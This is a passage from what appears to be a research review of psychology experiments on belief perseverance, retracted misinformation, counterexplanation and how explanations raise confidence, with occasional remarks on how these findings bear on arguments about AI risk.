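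Wegner and colleagues give good grounds for doubting that explanation causes all perseverance, and for treating performance estimates with particular caution, but they don't show that explanation plays no part. Anchoring on a false score can't explain the firefighter results, since nobody gave those students a number for the relationship. The hypothetical tasks were also a kind of advance warning, yet explaining still raised people's estimates. When people are asked for an explanation, giving one can apparently affect their beliefs even if they know there was never anything to explain.

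An experiment could test the two accounts against each other by independently varying whether participants are warned before or after receiving false feedback and whether they are asked to explain the feedback. It would collect ratings of both performance and ability. If explanation matters mainly for broader beliefs, the request to explain should change the ability ratings more than the performance ratings, whenever the warning comes.

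### News reports with a retraction

Since the 1990s, most research on discredited evidence has used news stories. People tend to keep using information in their reasoning after it has been retracted, which is called the *continued influence effect*. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read a news report that a waterworks has shut down because of dead fish in the water. The report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then states that there is no evidence against the company and that it complied with all standards. Participants still agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

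Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, summarise a large literature showing that retractions reduce the influence of misinformation but rarely eliminate it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, found the same effect with newly written stories.

Continued influence resembles belief perseverance, but *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) treats the two as separate paradigms. In the news experiments, people receive several small pieces of information about one event and later answer open-ended questions about it. Researchers often count how many answers refer to the retracted piece. Suppose a story blames a warehouse fire on carelessly stored flammable materials and then retracts that explanation. A participant who mentions the materials when asked why the fire spread so quickly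 may still believe they were there, or may be giving the only cause the story offered. In the firefighter study, by contrast, researchers asked students directly what they believed.

The retractions are also weaker than the one in the firefighter study, where the people who had invented the evidence told the students so. In the waterworks story, the company could be guilty even if there is no evidence against it, and some readers will suspect a cover-up. Greenspan and Loftus cite research showing that juries' verdicts reflect evidence a judge has told them to disregard. This is an even weaker example of perseverance, because courts often exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

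Mickelberg and colleagues describe one account of why retractions fail. Readers build a mental model of an event and update it as information arrives. Retracting the stated cause leaves a gap in the model, and people may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct one that lacks a cause. In support of this account, people can stop relying on the retracted cause when the correction supplies another, such as arson.

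This account differs from Anderson and colleagues' on what keeps the false belief in place. In the firefighter study, students had acquired their own reasons for the belief, and those reasons still seemed sound after the researchers withdrew the cases. A reader of the warehouse story may have no reason to think the materials were there except that nothing else explains the fire. Both accounts predict that information will be harder to dislodge when it has a causal role.

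Familiarity alone does not explain the effect very well. If people kept believing a false cause only because they had heard of it, a correction that repeated it should strengthen their belief. In the eye-movement study, a correction that explicitly reminded readers of the original claim reduced that claim's influence.

### Accusations against a person

Information about a person's character often has no causal role in a story. When it has none, withdrawing an accusation of bad behavior leaves no event unexplained, so the mental-model account predicts that people will discard the accusation fairly easily.

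The evidence for this is mixed. Mickelberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Ecker and Rodricks in which participants read mostly neutral statements about a student, along with a claim that he had slapped his girlfriend. Their impressions of him recovered completely after the claim was retracted. Thorson found that people still thought worse of a fictional political candidate after a false claim that he had taken donations from a convicted felon was corrected, but only when he belonged to the party they opposed. In another study, people still judged a patient more negatively after a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression was clearly retracted.

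A natural explanation is that people keep believing an accusation after the evidence is withdrawn when it fits something else they believe. Many partisans already expect the other side's politicians to be corrupt, and many people have prejudices about mental illness, but few think that university students typically hit their girlfriends. Mickelberg and colleagues tested a related idea by including details in the story itself that fit the accusation.

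Participants in their experiments read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. In the first experiment, the thirteenth statement was that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the fifteenth was that he and his own wife had met with a marriage therapist. The meeting doesn't imply an affair, but an affair would explain it. Some of the participants who read about the affair later read a retraction of it. A control group read instead that John had struggled to pronounce the items on a restaurant menu. All the participants then rated how likeable John was and answered questions about his behaviour.

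The three experiments used different accusations, and the retracted claim continued to influence impressions in only one of them. In the other two, participants discounted it fully. The same team had previously found no effect in four experiments, but participants in that earlier work rated John repeatedly as they read, which may have made the retraction more prominent. The new experiments moved the rating to the end to avoid this. Across the two papers, the effect appeared in one of seven experiments.

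Small samples are unlikely to be the main reason. The first of the three experiments had 301 participants, and the researchers had calculated that 244 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. They could still have missed smaller effects.

*Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (2015) reports a similar recovery. People thought less of a scientist after reading an accusation against him, but once they learned he had been exonerated, their opinion was very close to the control group's. In one of the two studies, they thought more highly of him than a comparison group did, but that group had not seen an article naming him as its author, and seeing it may have helped his reputation.

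These results count against any general rule that beliefs outlive their evidence. They also count against a simple version of the causal account, because the affair could explain the marriage therapist, yet most of the experiments found that the belief did not persist. The firefighter students had to find a relationship and, in many cases, write a page about it. Participants who read 27 sentences about John had no such task, and they may not have connected the affair with the therapist.

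### False memories after a debriefing

In some experiments, researchers give people false evidence about their own past. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which participants were led to believe they had gone on a hot-air balloon ride as children. After a debriefing, more than half of those who had formed a false memory gave it up. Another 38% said they still had the memory but no longer believed the ride had happened. Only one person still remembered the ride and believed it had happened.

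Psychologists call the middle category *nonbelieved memories*. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Jean Piaget, who could picture his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him when he was a small child. The nanny later admitted making the story up. Piaget stopped believing it but could still picture the scene.

A person can keep a vivid picture of an event, or a detailed story about it, after they have entirely stopped believing it. Researchers who ask only whether people can still describe the event will therefore overestimate how much belief remains.

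False beliefs can last longer than false memories. Greene and colleagues describe an experiment by Oeberst and others, who used suggestive interviews to implant memories of plausible childhood accidents or of getting lost. In the most suggestive condition, 56% of participants reported a false memory before an attempt to reverse the memories, and 23% did afterwards, but about 60% still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, after a full debriefing, about 25% still accepted or remembered it. Some of them may have been right, because the events were common and a parent who denies that a child ever got lost might have forgotten.

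Greene and colleagues tested an ordinary debriefing on 123 participants in a repeat of a famous experiment, in which a relative helps researchers invent a story about the participant getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. After two interviews by video call, the researchers explained that the story was false and where it had come from. They asked about memories and beliefs immediately afterwards and again after a delay, and judged that the debriefing had succeeded. This is encouraging, because the false event was personal and detailed, and participants had spent two interviews trying to remember it. Unlike the firefighter students, however, they had not been explaining why something was true in general, so they had no broader theory to defend once they learned the story was false.

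Results for false details in a scene are less consistent. In their first study, Greenspan and Loftus showed 373 students a 45-second video of a theft and then misled many of them with leading questions, for example by mentioning a woman's red jacket when it was grey. About a week after a typical debriefing, some students still gave the false answer. In a second study, with 439 participants, the effect disappeared when the debriefing named the false details. A debriefing that says only that some information was misleading leaves people to work out which memories to distrust, so the error may have survived in the first study as much because the debriefing was vague as because students were reluctant to change their minds.

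Greene and Murphy (2023) also used an explicit correction in *Debriefing works*. They showed participants two fake news stories about COVID-19 a second time and explained what was false about each. A week later, belief in the stories had fallen. Political claims seem harder to correct. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) found that standard debriefings were especially likely to fail with partisan content. A more thorough debriefing brought beliefs back to baseline, but it also required participants to affirm that the content was false, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how sincere or lasting the change was.

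## Experiments in which people explain more than one outcome

Researchers can ask people who have explained one outcome to explain a different one, which psychologists call *counterexplanation*. For example, a student who has explained why Carter might win then explains why Ford might. Unlike a debriefing, which challenges the evidence for a belief, counterexplanation leaves that evidence alone. It is mainly a way of correcting people's estimates, but it also helps to show why explaining an outcome raises them.

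The most popular account is based on availability, the tendency to judge an outcome as more likely when reasons for it come to mind easily. When the student later estimates Carter's chances, she remembers the reasons she has just written down and thinks of few reasons why Ford might win.

Koehler offered a different account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. He argued that people who explain or imagine a possibility (the *focal hypothesis*) temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. This assumption changes how they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and decide what to look for next. Someone explaining the psychiatric patient's suicide, for instance, asks what drove him to it instead of what will become of him, and goes back through the case history for signs of despair. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis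 as true should raise their confidence in it, which fits Carroll's finding that imagining an election result was enough to do so.

The two accounts overlap, because someone who has searched a case history for signs of despair will also remember them. They differ more clearly on what should undo the effect. If it comes from which reasons people remember, a second explanation should help only when it brings reasons for other outcomes to mind. But if people are focusing too narrowly on one hypothesis, breaking that focus may be enough, whatever they remember.

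### Risk-taking and firefighters again

Hirt and Markman tested counterexplanation on 307 Indiana University students, using a version of the firefighter materials. They changed the evidence so that the successful and the unsuccessful firefighter each gave two risky answers and two cautious ones. The evidence therefore showed no link between risk-taking and success, and students could find some support in it for whatever they had to explain.

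Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters (a positive link), some why they might make worse ones (a negative link), and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Other students explained two of these possibilities in turn. A control group did maths problems. Everyone then estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What students explained | Average estimate | Estimate if students had averaged |
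|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 0.32 | n/a |
| Positive link | 0.65 | n/a |
| Negative link | −0.17 | n/a |
| No link | 0.29 | n/a |
| Positive and negative links | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Positive link and no link | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Negative link and no link | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Relative to the control group, explaining a positive link raised the estimate by 0.33, and explaining a negative link lowered it by 0.49. Students who explained why there might be no link gave about the same estimate as the control group, although their estimates should have moved towards zero if explaining a hypothesis always raised belief in it. Perhaps it is hard to explain convincingly why something makes no difference.

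Students who explained two relationships gave nearly the same estimates as the control group, whichever two they explained and in whichever order. The simplest explanation, that they averaged the effects of two sets of reasons, fits the results poorly. The last column shows the estimates this would produce, calculated by averaging those of students who had explained only one of the two relationships. Students who explained both a positive link and no link should have given far higher estimates than those who explained both a negative link and no link, but their estimates were slightly lower. Chance is unlikely to have hidden a difference that large. On a separate 13-point rating of the relationship, averaging predicts a gap of about 2.1 points between these two groups, and the experiment easily detected a gap of 2.0 points between two of the single-explanation groups.

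Students also don't seem to have chosen the middle of the scale because explaining two incompatible relationships confused them. Their answers on the 13-point rating were significantly above the midpoint, as the control group's were. When giving their reasons, they hedged about as often (27%) as students who had explained one relationship (23%).

Students also rated their confidence in their own estimates. The average ratings were all between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 13 and did not differ significantly between groups. Explaining one relationship therefore changed what students believed without making them measurably more confident in it, so someone who does the exercise may not notice that it affected their opinion.

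Hirt and Markman think that giving a second explanation makes people realise the question is more open than they had thought, so they start to consider other possibilities on their own. The reasons students gave for their estimates fit this. Among students who had explained a negative link and then no link, 81% mentioned a positive link, the same share as in the control group, though nobody had asked them to explain one. Hirt and Markman attribute this to the *simulation heuristic*, judging how likely an outcome is by how easily one can construct scenarios that lead to it.

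The instructions for the second task could also explain this result. They said that the relationship students had just explained was obviously not the only possible one, a reminder that students who explained only one relationship never saw. The reminder alone might have led students who read it to disregard the exercise and give the opinion they would have had anyway.

### Explaining two wins for the same team

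In their second experiment, Hirt and Markman separated what people remember from what they predict. They gave 548 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison detailed information about two fictional high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Some students explained one result, and others explained two. Some of the second group explained a narrow win and a convincing win for the same team. Students then predicted the result and listed all the facts they could remember, marking which team each fact favoured.

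If recall drives the explanation effect, explaining a second win for the same team shouldn't weaken the effect, since it brings to mind no facts that favour the other team. Recall did stay lopsided after a second explanation. Of the remembered facts that favoured one team, an average of 71% favoured Medway among students who had explained one convincing Medway win, and 69% among those who had explained two. Among students who had explained Norwood wins instead, the share favouring Medway was 53% after one explanation and 56% after two. In the control group it was 62%.

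The results for the students' predictions were different. Hirt and Markman combined each student's predicted score and estimated chance of winning into a single number, measured in standard deviations. A higher number meant a prediction more favourable to Medway.

| What students explained | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | −0.17 |
| Convincing Norwood win | −0.58 |
| Narrow Norwood win | −0.25 |
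| Narrow Medway win | 0.12 |
| Convincing Medway win | 0.40 |
| Two Norwood wins | −0.01 |
| Two Medway wins | 0.10 |

Students who explained two Norwood wins made almost the same predictions as those who explained two Medway wins. Among students who explained one result, those who remembered more facts in a team's favour tended to give it better chances (average within-group correlation 0.36). Among those who explained two wins for the same team, the correlation was −0.11, so their predictions seem to have had little to do with the facts they could recall.

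This is strong evidence against the view that explaining works only by changing which facts people remember. Hirt and Markman suggest that it also supports Koehler, but that is less clear. They read him as saying that a second task breaks the inertia of the first. But a student who explains a narrow Norwood win after a convincing one is still assuming that Norwood wins. If assuming a hypothesis is enough to raise confidence in it, assuming a Norwood victory twice should have left Norwood ahead.

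The difficulty of the second task might be responsible. If students used their best reasons on the first win and had to find new ones for the second, they may have taken the struggle as a sign that the team wasn't so strong. The people who tried to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness seem to have made a similar inference. However, nobody measured how hard the task felt, and the students may have reused the same facts for both wins.

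The experiment's evidence about single explanations is also limited. In the table, students who explained a convincing win made predictions significantly different from the control group's, but students who explained a narrow win did not. The students who explained two results had again received a reminder, this time that nobody yet knew how the game would turn out.

### When the alternative is implausible

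Hirt and Markman's third experiment deals with this objection and measures probability directly. In May and June 1993, they recruited 115 people who knew a lot about baseball. Participants read about the seven teams in the National League East, a division of Major League Baseball. All except the control group then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first.

Some participants then explained how a different team might finish first. One group was assigned the St. Louis Cardinals, another was assigned the Chicago Cubs, and a third chose its own team. A fourth group was assigned the Florida Marlins, who were playing their first season. New teams usually do very badly, and the control group ranked the Marlins last by a wide margin.

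| What participants explained | Judged probability that the Expos finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining an Expos victory raised its judged probability by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 35). Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.6 to justify that increase. Everyone had read the same information about the teams, so the increase came from how participants thought about it.

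Explaining a second plausible winner removed most or all of this increase in estimates for the Expos, while explaining a Marlins victory removed very little. The Marlins group read the same instructions as the Cardinals and Cubs groups apart from the team's name. A second task, or a reminder that the season could end differently, is therefore not enough to correct the estimate if participants don't find the alternative believable. Across all the groups that explained a second team, participants who thought that team was less likely to win tended to give the Expos higher estimates (a correlation of 0.43).

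Participants also predicted where each team would finish. Those who had explained only an Expos victory put the Philadelphia Phillies at 3.2 on average, behind the Expos at 1.6. Those who had then explained a Cardinals or Cubs victory put the Phillies at about 2.0, ahead of the Expos, though neither task mentioned the Phillies. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, and well-informed participants knew this. Explaining an Expos victory seems to have made knowledgeable fans overlook the most obvious rival, and thinking about almost any other credible team seems to have reminded them of it.

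Participants who explained a victory by the Cardinals or the Cubs second did not rank that team significantly higher than the control group did. A finishing position is a cruder measure than a probability, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. Still, explaining a team's victory appears to raise its ranking much less when participants have just explained another team's victory.

Confidence did change in this experiment. Participants who explained only the Expos averaged 9.5 on the confidence scale, compared with 8.1 for the control group and between 7.5 and 8.0 for the groups that explained a plausible second winner. This doesn't contradict the firefighter result, because here Hirt and Markman asked how confident people were in their predictions about the Expos specifically, and intended the answer to measure belief in the focal hypothesis.

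People who know more about a subject seem to be less affected by explaining an outcome. Among participants who explained only the Expos, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.41). In the football experiment, students who knew more about the sport were also less affected by explaining a single result.

The baseball data are too imprecise to support Hirt and Markman's conclusion that counterexplanation "completely eliminated" the effect. With about nineteen people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups is roughly 13 points either way, so several points of the original increase could have remained.

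Returning to the control group's estimate doesn't make people accurate either. The control group ranked the Phillies and the Expos about equally, so if the Expos really had the 46% chance it gave them, the Phillies' chance should have been similar. That would leave less than 10% for the other five teams, four of which the control group considered reasonable contenders. Its estimate for the Expos was therefore probably already too high. The Phillies won the division, but a single result can't show whether the estimate was accurate.

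### Checking confidence against right answers

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) used questions with known answers to test whether thinking about the other side makes people more accurate. A typical question was whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right.

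In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in this way. Before answering ten more questions, they wrote down all the reasons they could think of for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was.

| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 9.1 | 2.8 |

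Listing reasons removed more than two thirds of the overconfidence. Nearly two thirds of that reduction came from a higher share of right answers and the rest from lower confidence, although the rise in right answers was not statistically significant by itself. The researchers also measured *calibration*, or how closely each level of confidence matched the share of right answers at that level. The typical gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 7.

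The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, participants wrote down one reason in its favour, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason in favour had almost no effect on overconfidence, which went from 9.8 points to 9.4. Writing a reason against reduced it from 7.4 to 5.2. That reduction was not statistically significant, but the improvement in calibration was.

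Koriat and colleagues were surprised that writing one supporting and one opposing reason didn't significantly improve calibration. They noticed that the opposing reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones, and suggested that even one supporting reason may be enough to set people's thinking in one direction. But writing both reasons may help as much as writing only an opposing one. On the researchers' calibration score, where lower is better, both groups improved by 0.006 (from 0.015 to 0.009 with only an opposing reason, and from 0.012 to 0.006 with both), although only the first improvement was statistically significant. A follow-up with 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, found no improvement, which gives the surprising result some support.

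Writing a supporting reason didn't raise confidence in the quiz, but explaining an Expos victory raised its judged probability a lot. This is probably because the quiz participants had chosen the hypothesis themselves. They had just picked an answer, presumably because of the reasons in its favour. Koriat and colleagues found that confidence was strongly related to the strength of the first reason people gave for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), and unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the answer they had rejected (0.00). Asking people for a supporting reason therefore had them do what they were already doing. Baseball fans had no particular reason to dwell on the Expos until an experimenter asked them to. If this is right, explaining should change people's minds most about hypotheses they would otherwise have given little thought.

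A careful search of memory may turn up the answer to a general-knowledge question, but not the future winner of a baseball division. The quiz shows that considering opposing reasons can improve people's judgments about what they know, though the improvement may not be the same size for predictions.

### Counterexplanation after a debriefing

In 1982, Craig Anderson, who had worked on the original firefighter study, tried counterexplanation as a remedy for belief perseverance. After learning that the evidence was false, participants explained why the opposite relationship might be true. In another version, which he called *inoculation*, participants explained both possible relationships before they saw any evidence. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that both versions reduced perseverance.

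The inoculation result is useful because these participants had no belief to correct when they wrote their explanations. They may have learned that either relationship is easy to explain, which made their own reasoning less impressive to them when they saw the evidence. However, this would be exhausting as an everyday precaution, because people would have to explain every possible conclusion before reading anything, and most of what they read would never need correcting.

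Anderson and Sechler (1986) studied explanations of hypothetical relationships. According to Hirt and Markman, explaining a relationship affected both how likely people thought it was and their later evaluations, and counterexplanation reduced the effect.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked whether people need such a specific exercise or can correct themselves when told to be fair. In one of their experiments, people with strong views on the death penalty read about research on whether it deters murder. People usually find fault with research that contradicts their views, and telling participants to be as objective as possible didn't prevent this. It helped to ask them to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The people told only to be objective were presumably willing to be fair and thought they already were.

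Schuette and Fazio (1995) found that motivation can reduce bias after all. People showed no bias in assessing the evidence when they were told that their judgments would be compared with those of a panel of experts and that they would have to justify their views to other participants. Someone who expects to defend a conclusion probably imagines objections to it, and so considers the opposite without being told to. Both of these experiments tested how people evaluate research on a controversial topic, so they are less direct evidence about the explanation effect than Anderson's are.

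Hirt and Markman's results make it unlikely that participants generally give moderate answers after a counterexplanation because they think the experimenter wants them. Participants who were trying to look balanced should also have lowered their estimates for the Expos after explaining a Marlins victory, but they didn't.

### Asking for too many alternatives

The Marlins result suggests that considering alternatives could do harm if it makes them look weak. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports this effect for hindsight bias. Participants who knew how an event had turned out listed either two or ten ways it might have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it difficult and showed more hindsight bias. They seem to have concluded from the difficulty that the actual outcome must have been likely all along.

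This result concerns hindsight, so it doesn't prove that listing many alternatives would strengthen belief in a hypothetical outcome. But it is consistent with the experiments in which people imagined diseases or recalled being assertive.

The quiz experiments show that a request for opposing reasons can easily become too demanding. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people to write one reason against their answer, but had to exclude 11 of them because they mostly wrote reasons in its favour. In the first experiment, people had to list every reason they could think of, with no set number to reach. They wrote only about three reasons per question on average, and their calibration improved greatly. Asking people for whatever alternatives they can find is probably safer than asking for ten.

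### Warnings and other people's counterarguments

Counterexplanation takes effort, and most people who have read a false story will not write an essay for the other side. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared it with two easier methods in an experiment with 251 people. In *counter-speech*, people read arguments against the false claim. In *awareness training*, they read about belief perseverance and how it could mislead them. Counter-speech had a very large effect, while counterexplanation and awareness training had medium effects.

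That experiment used an invented theory that few people could have had an opinion about. The same researchers then studied a real question in *Enhancing misinformation correction*. In that study, 876 people in the UK, aged 18 to 35, read a fabricated article claiming that companies do better when staff work remotely. Their average agreement with this claim rose from 4.08 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. A retraction lowered it only to 4.62, undoing about a quarter of the increase.

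The researchers counted participants as showing belief perseverance if their opinions had moved at least half a point towards the article's claim and were still at least half a point from where they started after the retraction. This was true of 364 participants, or 42%. In the earlier experiment the figure was 68.5%. The researchers think people with existing opinions are harder to influence, which seems reasonable.

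The 42% is probably too high, though. Participants rated different statements each time, to stop them from repeating their earlier answers, and that alone would have moved some people by half a point. There was also no comparison group that never saw the article. Individual changes between the first opinion and the one after the retraction had a standard deviation of about one point, twice the threshold.

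The 364 participants then received one of the treatments or, in the control group, answered unrelated questions. The researchers had assigned the treatments at random, so doubts about the 42% don't affect the comparison between treatments.

| Treatment | Remaining shift from first opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Unrelated questions (control group) | 1.41 |
| Awareness training | 0.84 |
| Counter-speech | 0.49 |
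| Both | 0.11 |

Both methods worked, and combining them brought the average opinion almost back to where it had started. But the standard deviation in the combined group was 1.02, so roughly a third of its members would have ended up more than a point above or below their original opinion.

It is also hard to tell how counter-speech affected the false belief. Participants in this group read three genuine arguments against the claim, with links to surveys and research. Learning that office workers get more done in some respect is a good reason to favour offices, even if the false article still has some influence. The two influences may have cancelled out, leaving people with their original opinion but for different reasons. A group that read the counter-speech without the false article would show how much the counter-speech moves opinion by itself. The same difficulty applies to counterarguments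 about AI risk, which can change minds by supplying new facts as well as by making people consider another outcome.

Awareness training avoids this problem because it doesn't cover remote work. Its success is a little surprising, since asking people to be objective had failed in 1984 and Wegner and colleagues' advance warnings had not protected people from false feedback. One difference is that the training described a particular mistake and illustrated it with an example, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have guessed they were supposed to change their answers, and that the study measured only short-term effects.

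### Finding a hypothesis and judging it

Explaining can affect which hypotheses people come up with and how good they then judge those hypotheses to be. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, measured the two effects separately. Students saw eight fishing lures, each made of two coloured shapes, and learned which ones had caught fish. After each lure, half the students explained why it might or might not have caught a fish, while the other half described it. The hidden rule was that lures with a pointed shape at the bottom catch fish.

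In the first experiment, with 86 students, 51% of those who explained found a correct rule, compared with 19% of those who described. The explainers mentioned about one feature of each lure, compared with nearly four for the describers, but they tended to use general terms such as "pointy" where the describers wrote "triangle". The explainers did no better on a memory test, so they probably didn't succeed by paying closer attention to the lures.

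Students then rated several possible rules. In the first experiment, with the eight results in front of them, explainers rated the correct rule slightly higher than describers did, but the difference was significant in only one of two analyses, and both groups' ratings were close to the top of the scale. A second experiment, with 164 students, used a 100-point scale and did not ask students to come up with a rule. Explainers rated the correct rule at 81.1 and describers at 84.9. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 points lower among explainers to about 4 points higher, so any boost from explaining was small at most.

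Brockbank and Walker's finding can be reconciled with Koehler's view that assuming a hypothesis changes how people weigh the evidence, if explaining distorts judgment mainly when people are handed a hypothesis and the evidence is too extensive or too vague to check. Neither condition held for Brockbank and Walker's students. They explained individual results without having to assume that a particular rule was true, and they were free to change their minds. They could also see all the evidence when they judged the rules, and checking a rule against eight pictures is much easier than estimating a baseball team's chances from pages of statistics.

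The lure experiments show a benefit of explaining that is often hard to see in the older research, where the experimenter chooses the hypothesis and any increase in belief looks like a bias. When people choose their own hypothesis, explaining can lead them to a correct idea that they would otherwise have missed, and they are then right to believe it more. Brockbank and Walker add that explaining might still affect evaluation when the task is more demanding, or when the explanation comes from somebody else, such as a teacher, though they tested neither possibility.

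## Experiments in which the explanation or story comes from someone else

In the patient, election and baseball experiments, participants came up with their own reasons. In other experiments, participants received someone else's explanation or story and then reported what they believed. This is closer to reading an argument about AI risk.

### Who gives the explanation

In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) ran five experiments of this kind, all on the same five topics. In the first, 130 people read short claims, for example that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. About half also read an explanation. The one for the Black Death claim described how people avoided the infected, stayed at home and, if they could afford it, escaped to the country. Confidence in the claims averaged 58.9% without an explanation and 70.0%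 with one.

This increase of 11 points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 17) multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Explaining an Expos victory multiplied the odds by about 2.6. This difference doesn't show that writing an explanation has more effect than reading one, because claims about medieval history and forecasts of a baseball season differ in too many other ways.

Both groups read the claim, so reading it can't by itself account for the difference. The difference might come from new information, since some readers may not have known how people behaved during the plague. Tešić and Hahn didn't compare people's confidence with the truth of the claims, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

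In the next two experiments, a speaker made the claims. A man called Dave tells Jimmy that quarantines ended the Black Death, and in some versions Jimmy asks how and Dave explains. People who read the explanation were more confident in the claim and also rated the speaker as more reliable, by 13 points in one experiment and 10 in the other. When the same people gave both ratings, the two were closely correlated (0.70). By one statistical estimate, about 90% of the explanation's effect on confidence came through its effect on trust in the speaker.

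That 90% deserves little weight because the analysis assumes that trusting Dave makes people believe his claim. People may also trust Dave because they already believe what he says, as some participants apparently did. Of 30 people who rated a speaker after reading his unexplained claim about vaccines, 11 wrote that it matched what they already knew, and they rated his reliability at 86% on average.

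A better test is to vary who is speaking, as Tešić and Hahn did in their last two experiments. In the larger one, which had 959 participants, some people read about experts, such as an immunologist discussing vaccines, and others about novices, such as a subway operator discussing vaccines.

| Speaker | Confidence in claim alone | Confidence with explanation | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
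| Novice | 49.0% | 60.3% | 1.6 |
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% | 1.3 |

An explanation raised belief in the novice's claim by about twice as many percentage points as it did for the expert's. The novice's claim also gained more when belief is measured in odds, so the gap isn't due only to the expert's higher starting point. Perhaps people assume that an expert could explain a claim, and so learn less from hearing the explanation. People still found the expert's claim without an explanation more convincing than the novice's claim with one.

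All of these explanations had received good ratings in an earlier study, and Tešić and Hahn suspect that a poor explanation might lower confidence. The speakers also had no obvious interest in persuading anyone, unlike an AI company explaining why its product is safe.

Listeners can also learn things from an explanation that the speaker never states. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, gives the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school and knows only one of them well. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, people infer that anatomy was her weak subject, since speakers in such cases tend to mention the less expected cause. Readers of a catastrophe scenario may make similar inferences from what its author chooses to explain. For instance, they might assume that experts agree about any step the author covers only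 briefly.

### Reading an explanation or writing one

Few experiments directly compare reading an explanation with writing one. Maguire and colleagues did so in 2011 with surprising events, such as someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People who read a plausible reason, that a power cut had stopped the alarm clock, found the event less surprising than people who had to think of a reason themselves.

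Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, take this to suggest that explanations people are given may have a stronger effect than ones they come up with themselves. But people who read about the power cut knew why the person had overslept, while the others could only guess. Both groups also knew that the event had happened, so the experiment measured surprise at a known event rather than belief in an uncertain one.

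Munnich and colleagues also describe a 1995 experiment by Wong, who showed people the findings of 12 studies of teaching, some real and some reversed. People found the results more obvious when an explanation came with them.

Their own two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, presented research findings as a journalist might report them. Participants read about four studies, including one on television and language delay in young children. Some explained a possible result without knowing it was the real one. Others learned the real result and explained it, and the rest learned the real result and read an explanation of it. Everyone then explained how the opposite result could have happened, and rated how surprising the real result was and how likely it was to hold up if somebody repeated the study.

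The researchers expected people who read an explanation to be the least surprised by the result and the most confident that it would hold up. They compared confidence eight times, once for each study in each experiment, and found only one significant difference. In that comparison, people who read an explanation were less confident (an average of 2.78 out of 5) than people who learned the result and wrote their own explanation (3.19).

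This is weak evidence that received explanations have no effect. Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining the opposite result may have removed any bias, as counterexplanation did in the baseball experiment. A simpler problem is that every participant had either written or read an explanation of the real result, so the experiments had no baseline for what people think without one. They do suggest that reading an explanation doesn't have a far larger effect than writing one, but with roughly 37 people per group in one experiment and 55 in the other, they could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

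### Explanations in place of evidence

Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, studied when people accept an explanation of how something could happen in place of evidence that it does. Suppose someone claims that children fail at school because their parents take no interest. A story about how an uninterested parent discourages a child would explain the claim, but a comparison of failure rates among children of interested and uninterested parents would be evidence for it.

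Brem and Rips asked 20 people to support their opinions on 16 social issues. Half of them said what evidence they would use to convince somebody, and 34.8% of their usable answers were evidence, while the rest were explanations. The other half could imagine any evidence they liked, and 57.6% of their usable answers were evidence. People therefore seem to offer explanations partly because they lack data. But those who could have invented strong evidence were about as satisfied with their general explanations (3.79 on a scale up to 7) as those who couldn't (3.81).

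In two further experiments, students rated the strength of arguments that the researchers had written.

| What supported the opinion | Rating when seen alone | Rating when seen beside other kinds of support |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 4.09 | 3.24 |
| Explanation told through one example | 4.25 | 2.96 |
| Field study with random assignment | 4.35 | 4.66 |

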